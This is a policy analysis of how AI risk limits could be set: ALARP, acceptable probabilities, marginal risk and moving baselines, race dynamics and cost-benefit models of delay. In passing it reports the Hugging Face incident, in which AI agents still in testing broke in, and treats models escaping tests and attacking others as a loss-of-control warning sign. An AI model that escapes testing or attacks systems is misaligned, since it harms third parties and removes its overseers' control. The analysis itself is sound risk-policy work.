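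ALARP transfers better to AI. Under most AI safety frameworks, a developer whose safeguards meet the standard has done enough. Under ALARP, a developer whose risk falls in the middle band would also have to explain why it had not added the next protection. Monitoring requires a lot of computing power, but that would justify leaving it out only if the cost were grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

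Another practice AI could borrow is letting someone other than the company set the limit. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that the US aviation regulator decides how often catastrophic accidents are acceptable. Koessler and colleagues also think regulators are better placed to set the limit, because most of the harm would fall on people outside the company.

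Other industries' numerical risk limits are harder to apply to AI, partly because they vary so widely. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable yearly probability ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. AI also lacks an obvious unit for measuring risk, like the flight-hour, since one model may run as thousands of copies at once. A nuclear regulator can concentrate on people who live near the plant (within 50 miles, under one American rule), but an AI-assisted cyberattack can happen anywhere. Attackers also look for new ways around safeguards, whereas mechanical failures are not deliberate.

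### Limits adopted so far

The companies that signed the Seoul agreement also promised to set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately reduced. The agreement let them define these thresholds by likelihood and severity, but most used model capabilities instead.

Some frameworks, including OpenAI's, put a number on severity. Stelling and colleagues quote xAI's framework, which sets a threshold of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or from cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure. But in late 2025, none of the twelve companies they examined had combined severity with an acceptable probability or set a strict measurable standard for safeguards, such as a success rate below 1% for attempts to get around them.

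Under the European Union's code of practice, developers should decide in advance what risk they will accept and add a safety margin. Ziosi and colleagues explain that the margin should allow for abilities that tests missed, improvements after testing and safeguards that fail. Developers may express their estimates as numbers or in words such as "moderate" and "critical". The code's example of a numerical estimate has X and Y in place of the percentages and the damage in euros, so developers must choose their own figures.

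International proposals have mostly avoided probabilities too. The World Internet Conference's report of November 2026, which had contributors from Chinese companies and several Western universities, ranks risks by urgency and possible consequences but sets no numerical limits. It also describes campaigns for "red lines" on abilities such as unauthorised self-replication and help with making weapons. These would be limits on capability, although their supporters often call the forbidden abilities unacceptable risks.

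Caputo and colleagues use sample numbers to show how a set of risk tiers would work. In their example, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable, but they leave the real cut-offs to public debate. Any cut-off also depends on what the percentage applies to, since a 1% chance per model, per company and per year are very different limits.

### Ten models at 0.5% each

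Suppose a regulator allows any model with at most a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe. If ten models are at that limit and their risks are independent, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.995^10, or about 4.9%.

| Models at the limit | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 4.9% |
| 50 | 22% |
| 100 | 39% |

If five companies each released four models a year, they would release 100 models in five years. Every company could obey the rule while the public faced a total risk that the regulator would not have approved for a single model. Caputo and colleagues similarly observe that society accepts the risk from all companies together, although most risk management covers one company at a time.

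Treating the models' risks as independent is a simplification. If all ten models shared one flaw, so that either all or none would cause a catastrophe, the total risk would stay at 0.5%. If no two could fail in the same circumstances, it would be 5%. The real total is probably in between, because companies use similar methods but have different safeguards and customers. A long period without a catastrophe could also justify lower estimates for later models, provided those models were not much more capable.

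A regulator that wanted to keep the total risk from ten models at 0.5% would have to limit each to about 0.05%. It would also need to define what counts as a new model. Anthropic released versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of Fable between June and November 2026, and a company could stay within a per-model limit by calling several risky updates one model. A yearly limit for the whole industry would avoid this problem, but somebody would then have to divide it among competitors.

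The same problem arises within one model. American regulators used to limit the risk from a rocket launch to 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and the blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, about the same total. An AI developer with separate limits for biology, hacking and loss of control should likewise check what they add up to. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies rarely do this, and that there is no settled method for adding up harms as different as deaths, lost money and violations of rights.

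### How people estimate the chance of catastrophe

Applying any of these limits requires an estimate of the risk. Risk is easiest to estimate for cyberattacks. Ziosi and colleagues describe a method that researchers have applied to nine kinds of attack. The researchers divide a typical attack into steps and estimate how often each step succeeds without AI. They then use test results and expert judgement to estimate how much AI changes each step, and combine the estimates. Caputo and colleagues think cyberattacks suit this approach because past attacks are well recorded, and because AI will probably cause many small incidents before a very large one. Analysts can use the small incidents to correct their estimates.

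Small errors grow quickly when the probabilities of the steps are multiplied together. Suppose a catastrophe requires five things to go wrong, and analysts give each a 30% chance if the earlier ones have happened. Their estimate of the overall chance is 0.3^5, or about 0.24%. If the true figure for every step is half as high, the overall chance is about 0.008%. If it is twice as high, the overall chance is about 7.8%, roughly a thousand times more.

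The likelihood of loss of control is even harder to estimate, because nobody has records of a severe case. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident "unprecedented". An estimate based only on how often similar incidents had happened would have put its likelihood at zero the day before it began.

Much of the public debate therefore relies on personal judgement. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill everyone, and Fortune quotes him as putting the chance at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade". He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. But ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026) reports that he called the risk from existing models "low" and said he was worried about AI that might soon improve itself.

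Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, said that 10% "seems a not unreasonable estimate". Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) also reports that the safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that others give much higher estimates than Hubinger.

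Older surveys produced lower typical figures. EA Crux Project's *The Case FOR AI Existential Risk* lists a 2023 survey of almost 2,800 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5% and mean was 14.4%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high answers. In a separate forecasting tournament, superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting world events) put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%. The researchers answered a broader question, which covered humanity permanently losing its power as well as extinction. Both exercises took place well before the models of 2026 existed.

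A 10% chance of extinction in ten years is about 1% a year. Since extinction would kill everyone, each person's yearly risk of death from it would also be about 1%, which is about 100 times the level that is unacceptable under the British nuclear limits. The superforecasters' 0.38%, spread evenly until 2100, is about 1 in 20,000 a year. That is below the unacceptable level but still about 50 times the level that counts as broadly acceptable.

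The comparison is rough because the British limits apply to a single plant, while the forecasts cover all AI development. But even the lowest of these estimates falls in the range where a nuclear operator would have to keep reducing the risk as far as reasonably practicable. People who put the risk at 0.38% and people who put it at 10% may therefore agree that developers should do more to reduce it, even if they disagree about whether to stop.

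A company cannot decide from these forecasts whether to train its next model. Hubinger's 10% estimate covers a decade of work by every developer, and he thinks today's models contribute little to it. Applying a limit to each model would require estimating how much of the total risk comes from a single training run, including the chance that the run leads to a more dangerous successor.

### Whether a poor estimate is better than none

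The main objection to risk thresholds is that nobody can measure these probabilities. A limit of 0.5% seems pointless if honest estimates of the same danger range from 0.008% to 7.8%. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a single number can give a false sense of precision. Koessler and colleagues add that a company has an incentive to estimate low if a high estimate would stop its work, and the mathematics can make a guess that suits the company look credible.

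The usual reply is that a company that refuses to give a number still implies one through its decisions. Koessler and colleagues argue that companies implicitly decide how much risk to accept each time they train or release a model. Stelling and colleagues likewise note that a company without a stated limit sets one through its choice of safeguards, and that outsiders find an unstated limit hard to examine.

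Suppose a release would bring $10 billion in benefits but could cause a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of damage. On those figures alone, the release is worthwhile only if the chance of catastrophe is below 1%. A company that goes ahead is therefore acting as if the chance were below 1%, or as if some of the damage did not matter to it. Critics can ask the company which it believes, even if it has never written down a percentage.

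This reply shows that a judgement is unavoidable, but not that a number produced under pressure will be accurate or that a company should rely on it. Koessler and colleagues suggest protections such as using outside assessors and asking different experts to estimate different steps of an attack, so that no one person can easily adjust the final answer. Regulators could also make their own estimates.

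Where numerical risk estimates are too uncertain to be useful, Caputo and colleagues would describe a few representative disasters in advance and treat signs that one is partly occurring as a reason to move to a higher risk tier. For example, models escaping a test and attacking another company would count as part of a loss-of-control disaster. Under this rule, the Hugging Face incident would have triggered stronger precautions without anyone having to agree on the probability of disaster.

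For dangers that analysts can estimate, the decision can depend heavily on which estimate in the range is compared with the limit. With a limit of 0.5%, the middle estimate of 0.24% in the five-step example would let a developer proceed, while the upper estimate of 7.8% would stop it. The European code's safety margin favours using the upper end. Doing so would sometimes block a harmless model, but it would also give developers a reason to find better evidence, since narrowing the range would be one way to get permission to continue.

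## Marginal risk: counting only the danger a new model adds

A developer whose model exceeds a risk limit can reply that much of the danger already existed, because someone planning an attack can use a search engine, a textbook or a rival's model. Marginal risk excludes that existing danger. An analyst estimates marginal risk by subtracting a baseline, the risk in a world without the new model, from the risk in the same world with it.

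Suppose criminals with only search engines and ordinary software would carry out two serious attacks a year. AI models already on the market have raised this to five, and a new model would raise it to six. That is one more attack a year than today, but four more than without AI. A regulator that tolerated two extra attacks a year would approve the model if it measured from today's level, but reject it if it measured from the level without AI.

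The baseline also affects who gets the blame. Suppose two companies publish equally dangerous models, and either model alone would raise the number of attacks from two to five a year. An attacker needs only one of them, so the second release adds no attacks. Once both are available, each company can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would prevent no attacks, even though the two models together cause three a year.

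### The California report

Governor Gavin Newsom requested expert advice on AI in September 2024, the month he vetoed the frontier AI safety bill SB 1047. The resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), sorts AI's risks by the strength of the evidence. Scams, biased output and fake intimate images had clearly caused harm. The evidence for AI-assisted hacking, biological attacks and loss of control was growing but inconclusive. Some experts thought these dangers were decades away, while others thought large-scale harm could come within months.

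Bommasani and colleagues recommend that policymakers focus on marginal risk, meaning any risk AI models create beyond those society is used to from earlier technologies, such as search engines. A legislature following this approach would not restrict a chatbot for repeating information found in any library. Researchers can test for marginal risk directly by giving one group of volunteers a search engine and another group a search engine and the model, then comparing how far each gets with a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task.

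The comparison can count against the developer. Bommasani and colleagues cite a finding that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists, which suggests a danger well beyond that of a search engine. They also compare AI with what came before it, so their baseline doesn't change when another company releases a powerful model. This means a developer can't use their recommendation to justify releasing a dangerous model because a rival already has one.

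### Fixed and moving baselines

Companies have to choose whether to measure marginal risk against a baseline fixed at some date or one that moves as other models appear. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* describes drawbacks to both. A fixed baseline is clear and consistent, but it could hold back a careful company while others went ahead with weaker safeguards. It also ignores changes in the world unrelated to AI. A moving baseline accounts for these changes, but it allows what the Forum calls "risk creep", in which many small increases add up to a large one. One irresponsible release can also shift the baseline for everybody.

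The Forum reports that in 2025 Microsoft, Meta and Amazon all compared a new model with tools that were already available. Microsoft's comparison included open-weight models, and Meta's included other frontier models. Under this approach, a dangerous ability stops counting against a new model once someone else has made it widely available. Anthropic instead used a fixed 2023 baseline when it first assessed what a model could do without safeguards. Its July 2026 policy still uses this baseline in part, defining help with new biological and chemical weapons by comparison with a world that has only the best models of 2023.

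To see how risk creep works, suppose the yearly chance of an AI-assisted catastrophe starts at 2%, and a regulator approves any model that adds at most one percentage point to the current total. Companies then release ten models, each of which adds half a point.

| Models released | Total risk | Added by the latest model | Added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | – | – |
| 1 | 2.5% | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
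| 2 | 3% | 0.5 points | 1 point |
| 3 | 3.5% | 0.5 points | 1.5 points |
| 10 | 7% | 0.5 points | 5 points |

Every developer truthfully reports a small added risk and gets approval, but the total risk more than triples. If the regulator had kept the 2% baseline, it would have approved two models and refused the third.

Each later addition is even smaller as a proportion of the total risk. The first model raises the total by a quarter, from 2% to 2.5%, while the tenth raises it by only about 8%, from 6.5% to 7%. A rule against "meaningful" increases could therefore become easier to satisfy as the total risk rose.

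The fixed baseline is also unfair, because the third developer must wait even though its model is no more dangerous than the first two. Companies would therefore have a reason to rush to be among the first. And if cheaper laboratory equipment raised the risk from 2% to 3%, the regulator would have to refuse every model, including the first. The regulator could solve this second problem by adjusting the baseline for changes outside AI but not for other companies' models.

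### What companies may do when a rival is careless

Several safety frameworks let a developer relax its safeguards because of what a competitor has done. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets OpenAI lower its requirements for a kind of ability if it can "rigorously confirm" that another company has developed or released a model at the High or Critical level of that ability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce it publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other company's.

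The clause attracted criticism when OpenAI published it in April 2025 (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI's public summary, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, describes the clause as a response to a rival's release. The framework itself also covers models that a rival has developed but not released, which OpenAI would find much harder to confirm.

Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of dangerous requests, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop 50%. OpenAI could let its own rate fall to 60% and still stop more than the rival. It could also argue that overall risk had barely changed, since anyone it turned away could already use the rival's model. If every company had a clause allowing this, one careless release could lead all the others to weaken their safeguards.

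Rivals' models also affect OpenAI's ordinary decisions. When its Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments". OpenAI has to make an announcement only when it formally lowers its requirements, so outsiders might not learn how much a rival's model influenced an ordinary approval. OpenAI's rewrite of the framework could change both provisions.

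Google's clause, in the version the Forum describes, lets the company protect a model's weights less strictly if the model's abilities resemble those of widely available models that "have not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". This is partly reasonable, because securing the weights does little good if thieves can download an equivalent model. But a model that has been available for a few months without causing a catastrophe could still have a 1% chance of causing one each year.

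Anthropic has put more conditions on this kind of argument. Under its July 2026 policy, they apply when the company thinks the AI industry as a whole is creating a high level of risk but justifies going ahead partly because its own contribution is small. Anthropic must then publish a comparison with its competitors, explain how the comparison affected its decision, describe the benefits of continuing, and report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy need the agreement of both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company.

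Anthropic also promises to admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the total. That would make risk creep visible, but the policy sets no level of total risk at which the company must stop. Anthropic also defines its argument in terms of "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Anthropic can't avoid those risks by acting alone, but if every company assumed the same about the others, they would all treat the whole danger as unavoidable even though they were creating it together.

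### "If we stop, others will continue"

The same reasoning can justify continuing to develop frontier models at all, if the baseline is a world in which one company stops and its rivals don't. When Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

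The marginal-risk argument is a serious one. Suppose five companies are equally likely to be the first to build a system powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. If the most careful company is first, the chance of a catastrophe is 5%. If any of the others is first, it is 15%. The overall risk is the average, 13%. If the careful company gives up its profits and drops out, and the others are still equally likely to be first, the risk rises to 15%.

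A company that left the frontier would also lose influence. Its researchers would no longer have the newest models to study, and it could no longer show rivals that strong safeguards are affordable. Governments might listen to it less. In June 2026, Anthropic said the world should have the option to pause, but warned that a unilateral or badly coordinated slowdown could reduce safety if less cautious developers kept going (The Irish Times, *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development*, 2026).

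The fear is greatest when the rival is a state. Axios reports that American laboratories and policymakers worry about ceding the frontier to China, whose open-weight models are catching up. An authoritarian government with the most powerful systems could use them against its own people and other countries. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a country a few months behind might never catch up, and that each side would be too tempted to break a treaty. The commentator Hunter Ash adds that nuclear deterrence would not carry over to superintelligence. A country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, and its enemy can fire back. Ash thinks that building superintelligence is the same act as using it, and that the loser gets no chance to retaliate.

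### Irving's reply

Geoffrey Irving has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, and is now at Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. In an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in June 2026, he said that the right time to slow down was now or in the past. He called a slowdown by one company "hard", but said that fewer than ten people, mostly company heads and national leaders, could probably agree to slow the whole field. He thought a company that made a stand might bring that agreement a lot closer. He added that the heads of laboratories don't want to hear this, and that the argument for slowing down only together is very convenient for them.

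By August, after the Hugging Face break-in, Irving had gone further, saying in a statement that Mowshowitz quotes that he did not think it rational for anyone to do capabilities research at a frontier laboratory. He argued that if one laboratory stopped, it would be easier for others to stop, and that the danger was now great enough to justify going first. He acknowledged that this conclusion was not obvious and depended on how dangerous the situation was.

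In the five-company example, his reply depends on how likely the careful company's halt would be to persuade the others to stop until they could all bring their risk down to 5%. If that chance were 20%, the expected risk after the halt would be 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 15%, or 13%, the same as if the company had continued. With any higher chance, stopping alone would make everyone safer. The original calculation assumed the chance was zero.

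*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an August 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, examines the same question with game theory. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by continuing, regardless of what the other does, even though each would prefer that they both stop. The essay compares this with a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to stop if it is sure the other will too.

Whether two developers racing to build superintelligence would want to cheat on an agreement to stop depends on the danger. Let q be the chance that building it ends in disaster, W the value of winning the race, and D the size of the loss in a disaster. If both stop, each gets zero. A developer that continues after its rival has stopped can expect (1 − q)W − qD. This is negative when q is greater than W/(W + D), so neither wants to cheat above that threshold. The threshold is 10% if D is nine times W,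 and 1% if D is 99 times W. Ash had put the threshold well above 50%, which would be right only if D were no larger than W.

However, even in a stag hunt, a developer that is sure its rival will continue should continue too. Stopping is worthwhile only if the rival is likely enough to stop. If losing the race is as bad as winning it is good, then under the essay's payoffs that probability must be at least (1 − q)W/(qD). The table gives this minimum when disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good.

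| Chance that building ends in disaster | How likely the rival must be to stop |
|---|---|
| 10% | 100% |
| 15% | 63% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 30% | 26% |

This supports Irving's point that the answer depends on the danger. At 10%, a developer would need a guarantee that its rival would stop, but at 30% a one-in-four chance of that is almost enough. The weight given to disaster matters just as much. If disaster were 99 times as bad as winning is good, a developer facing a 10% danger would need only a 9% chance that its rival would stop.

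Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, describes an economic model of two firms developing a technology that becomes more likely to destroy them both as it advances. If each can observe the other closely enough, both eventually stop, but each would prefer to stop second, after confirming that its rival has stopped. If the first firm halted publicly and outsiders could check, the second would have that confirmation, but the first would have to take the risk of stopping first.

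### Facts that would settle the argument

A company's lead over its rivals determines how long it can pause without falling behind. A company six months ahead could halt for three months and still lead. Anthropic accepts this in its policy. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a model able to automate AI research, it promises to delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until its lead is no longer significant. OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026 and still released Astra on 3 September, so a company can halt briefly without losing its position. However, a company one month ahead that halted for a year would probably lose its lead.

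The two sides also disagree about how much followers depend on the leader. A leader shows which methods work and attracts investment to the field, and its rivals can train their own models on its outputs. If followers rely heavily on this help, they would also slow down if the leader stopped, and a company that counts only its own model's danger underestimates what stopping would achieve. Samuel Hammond, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, says that cyberdefenders have little time before open-weight models match Anthropic's Mythos. That suggests followers catch up quickly, but they could be doing so by copying the leader or by making the same discoveries independently.

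Racing may also increase the danger, because developers under pressure have less time for safety work. In the example where disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, suppose a lone developer would have a 10% chance of causing a disaster. If a second developer joining raised the chance of disaster above 20%, the second would do better to stay out, even if it knew the first would never stop. The essay's model leaves out this effect by keeping the danger the same however many developers are racing.

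An agreement is also worth little to a company that can't tell whether its rivals are keeping it. Aschenbrenner thinks it would be too easy for a country to secretly restart its work. Irving would use monitoring, audits and inspections, but accepts that they would not affect every country equally. Better verification would weaken the case for continuing, because a developer that stopped could be more confident that its rivals had stopped too.

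In August, Mowshowitz did not agree with Irving that the danger already justified stopping unilaterally, but he was much less sure than he had been two weeks earlier. By September, according to Axios, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He was arguing for slowing down, not halting, but anyone who shares his assessment can't consistently treat the danger as negligible when calculating whether to go first.

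The argument that others will continue is therefore a good reason for a company with a small lead not to promise a long halt that would hold whatever its rivals do, but a weak reason to refuse a short public halt that ends if rivals don't respond.

### Limiting the total as well

Marginal risk is the right measure of how much a particular model contributes to the danger. Blocking a model that adds no danger deprives people of its benefits without making anyone safer. Using this measure also focuses scrutiny on the models that change what attackers can do.

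Marginal risk is much less reliable as a justification for continuing. In the ten-model example, the total risk could keep rising to 20% or 50% without any developer breaking the rule. Governments can reason the same way as companies. Axios reports that Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

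Small additions to risk are also hard to measure. Analysts whose estimates of the probability of a catastrophe range from well under 1% to nearly 8% can't reliably detect a change of half a percentage point. They can usually tell whether a new model helps volunteers more than an old one does, but that comparison doesn't measure how much danger the old one had already created.

A developer could reduce these problems by publishing two estimates, one of the risk its model adds today and one of how much total risk has risen since a fixed date. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that companies commit to safeguards at least as strict as the current industry standard, and share enough information for others to check. That would keep safeguards from getting worse, but total risk could still grow as models became more capable. Somebody would need the authority to tell the third developer in the example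 to wait, even though its model was no more dangerous than the two before it, to limit that growth.

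## Weighing benefits, risks and the cost of delay

A limit on risk, whether for one model or for all models together, does not account for the benefits of taking that risk. The obvious remedy is to measure benefits and harms on the same scale and continue development if the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm. Expected values are weighted by probability, so a 5% chance of losing $1 trillion counts as a loss of $50 billion.

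This rule can lead to a bad decision. Suppose a new system would bring benefits worth $100 billion and has a 5% chance of doing $1 trillion of damage. The benefits are twice the expected harm of $50 billion, so the rule would permit going ahead. But if six months of extra work would cut the chance of damage to 1% and postpone benefits worth $5 billion, waiting would remove $40 billion of expected harm, eight times the value of the postponed benefits. The choice is usually between building now and building later, and waiting is worthwhile if it reduces expected harm by more than the value of the benefits it postpones.

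### The cost of a year's delay

The calculation is simplest in lives. About 170,000 people die every day, according to Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. That is 62 million a year, or about 0.75% of everyone alive. Assume that advanced AI would prevent all these deaths from the day it arrived, that a disaster would kill everyone, that only people alive today count, and that a delay changes nothing except the risk. A year's delay then costs 0.75% of humanity. It breaks even if it cuts the chance of extinction by 0.75 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9.25%. (The exact figure is slightly lower, because the AI could save those people only if it didn't kill everyone.)

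If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, the break-even point would fall to 0.075 percentage points. Deaths that existing models could help prevent shouldn't count, since people could still use those models during a delay. Counting years of life instead of lives can lower the break-even point further. If each person saved would gain 10 years, while the average person would lose 40 to extinction, a year's delay would break even at about 0.019 percentage points.

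These numbers are small, but the harm from delay is real. Amodei, who thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Whether a delay is justified also depends on the starting risk. If it is 10%, a year of safety work has to remove only 7.5% of that risk to justify the most harmful delay. If it is 1%, the work has to remove 75% of it, and below 0.75% no amount of progress would be enough.

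Counting future generations changes the answer much more, because extinction would prevent all their lives, while a year's delay would leave most of them only slightly worse off.

| Future lives counted for each person alive today | Break-even if AI prevents all deaths | Break-even if AI prevents a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 points | 0.075 points |
| 1 | 0.375 points | 0.0375 points |
| 10 | 0.068 points | 0.0068 points |
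| 1,000 | 0.00075 points | 0.000075 points |

The figures in the last row are too low if AI would also protect humanity from other disasters. If war and pandemics carried a 0.01% yearly chance of extinction that AI would remove, a year's delay would have to cut AI risk by at least 0.01 percentage points to be worthwhile, no matter how many future people the calculation included.

### Growth against extinction

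AI could also make people richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Jones (2023) asks how much risk of extinction that would justify. He imagines an AI that raises everyone's consumption by 10% for each year it runs but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. He values a year of an average American's life at about $250,000, roughly six times what that person consumes in a year. A 1% risk therefore costs the equivalent of 6% of consumption. That is less than the 10% gain, so society should run the AI. If the risk were 2% a year, the cost would be 12%, and society should switch it off immediately.

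In general, society should continue as long as v × δ is less than g, where g is the growth from another year of AI, δ is the risk, and v is the value of a year of life as a multiple of yearly consumption. As people get richer, v rises because extra money matters less to them relative to staying alive. With 10% growth and a 1% risk, society should stop when v reaches 10.

How soon that happens depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with γ. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, and if it is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. With γ at 1, Jones finds that society should run the AI for 40 years, making people 55 times richer at a one-in-three risk of extinction. With γ at 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk has reached 4%.

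Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk, taken when society adopts the AI. The table shows the highest chance of extinction worth accepting.

| γ | 10% yearly growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Even infinite wealth adds little to the value of life when γ is 2. On Jones's scale, a year of life today is worth 6 units, and no amount of consumption can raise it above 7. That gain is a seventh of the maximum, which makes the acceptable risk about 14%. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would eventually deliver much of the gain anyway, which halves the acceptable risk to 7.1%.

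Longer lives don't lose value in this way. Someone who avoids dying of cancer gains what extinction would take away, so the acceptable risk rises to more than a quarter if AI halves the death rate. The case for taking large risks therefore depends much more on medicine than on wealth, unless γ is close to 1 or below. Jones finds such low values unappealing, because at 1 or below people would accept any risk short of certain extinction for infinite consumption. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also puts the turning point at 1, above which its planner tolerates very little extinction risk, however much AI speeds up growth.

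When Jones gives the future more weight and AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk for γ of 2 rises from about 30% to 91%. This seems to contradict the earlier table, but Jones is comparing using the AI now with never using it. Never using it would deny longer lives to every future generation, whereas a year's delay would deny them to hardly anyone. Concern for the future can therefore be an equally strong argument against a permanent ban and for a delay.

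Jones acknowledges that waiting until the risk is lower may be best, and that his first paper leaves out this option. Houlden (2024) added pauses to the model. Because of a coding error, the published results missed some cases in which a pause was optimal. The corrected code, released in August 2025, includes them.

Spending on safety can also reduce risk without delaying AI progress. American policymakers value a life at $10 million, which makes avoiding a 1% risk of death worth $100,000 to each person. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified in most of the cases he considers, even if future generations count for nothing. Growth might help pay for this. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes a model by Aschenbrenner in which faster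 growth raises the risk in any given year but makes society rich enough to spend heavily on safety sooner, so there are fewer dangerous years. That argument depends on people spending the money on safety.

### Bostrom's argument for short delays

The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. He considers only people alive today and assumes that they have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing, so that everyone's yearly risk of death stayed at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone, building it now gives them a higher life expectancy than never building it when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence would raise their remaining life expectancy only to 60 years,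 the limit falls to 33%.

Bostrom then lets people choose when to launch. Call the initial risk p and the yearly rate at which safety work reduces it r. Before launch, people die at a rate m₀ (one in 40 a year), and after a successful launch at m₁ (one in 1,400). The best delay is:

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

If the formula gives a negative number, people should launch immediately.

| Initial risk | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
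|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | No delay | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | No delay | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | No delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

When safety work is very fast, a short delay is enough, and when it is very slow, waiting usually achieves too little to be worthwhile. The longest delays are justified when risk is high and safety work reduces it at a moderate speed.

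The formula overstates how many people would die during a short delay, though. It uses a death rate of one in 40, or 2.5% a year, which is more than three times the actual 0.75%. Bostrom chose that rate to match an average of 40 remaining years of life, but most of those deaths are decades away. With a rate of 0.75%, the best delay for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year rises from eight months to about 11 years. On Bostrom's other assumptions, the best delay is somewhere between the two, because people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age.

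Other changes have smaller effects. Caring less about the distant future favours waiting, unless life after superintelligence would be so much better that people are impatient for it to begin. Giving extra weight to those who are badly off favours speed, because old and sick people have less time to wait and poor people have less to lose.

Bostrom's main practical conclusion is that developers should reach superintelligence quickly, then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth." He expects safety research to advance fastest just after a superintelligent system exists, because researchers can then study the system directly and use it to help them. He also warns that a badly run pause could move development to less careful countries, lead to a surveillance state or turn into a permanent ban.

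### Whether to wait early or late

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about timing. Gan models the period between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that outperforms top human experts at almost everything. Using the AI Futures Project's judgements, he assumes that at full speed this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance that people permanently lose control.

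In Gan's model, a month's pause is worthwhile if the safety knowledge it produces prevents more risk later than people face while they wait. At the start, most of the risk lies ahead and the current system is fairly safe. A month of research at the usual level removes 8.3% of all later risk. By month 16, little later risk is left to prevent, and the existing system is so dangerous that each month spent with it does more harm than good.

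If safety research triples in productivity as models improve, and half of what researchers learn early becomes useless for later models, the best time to begin a 12-month pause moves from the start to the ninth month. Even then, waiting helps only slightly. Pausing at the start would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 30%, and pausing in the ninth month would cut it to 27%.

Bostrom and Gan therefore disagree mainly about how far lessons from today's models will apply to much stronger ones and how dangerous a system is before release. In Bostrom's main model, a finished system poses no risk until its developer launches it. The break-in at Hugging Face by agents still in testing suggests that this assumption is too optimistic.

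Gan's figures also show how easily the benefits of delay can exceed its harms. At the start, a month's pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 2.9 percentage points, while 0.06% of living people die in a month. If the full-speed risk were 5% instead of 75%, and the rest of the model stayed the same, the pause would still lower the chance of catastrophe by about 0.4 points. At that lower risk, the benefits and harms would balance if a month of research removed roughly 1.5% of later risk. But nobody has measured how much risk safety research removes, and Gan fitted the 8.3% figure for it to the AI Futures Project's judgements.

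### The value of keeping the choice open

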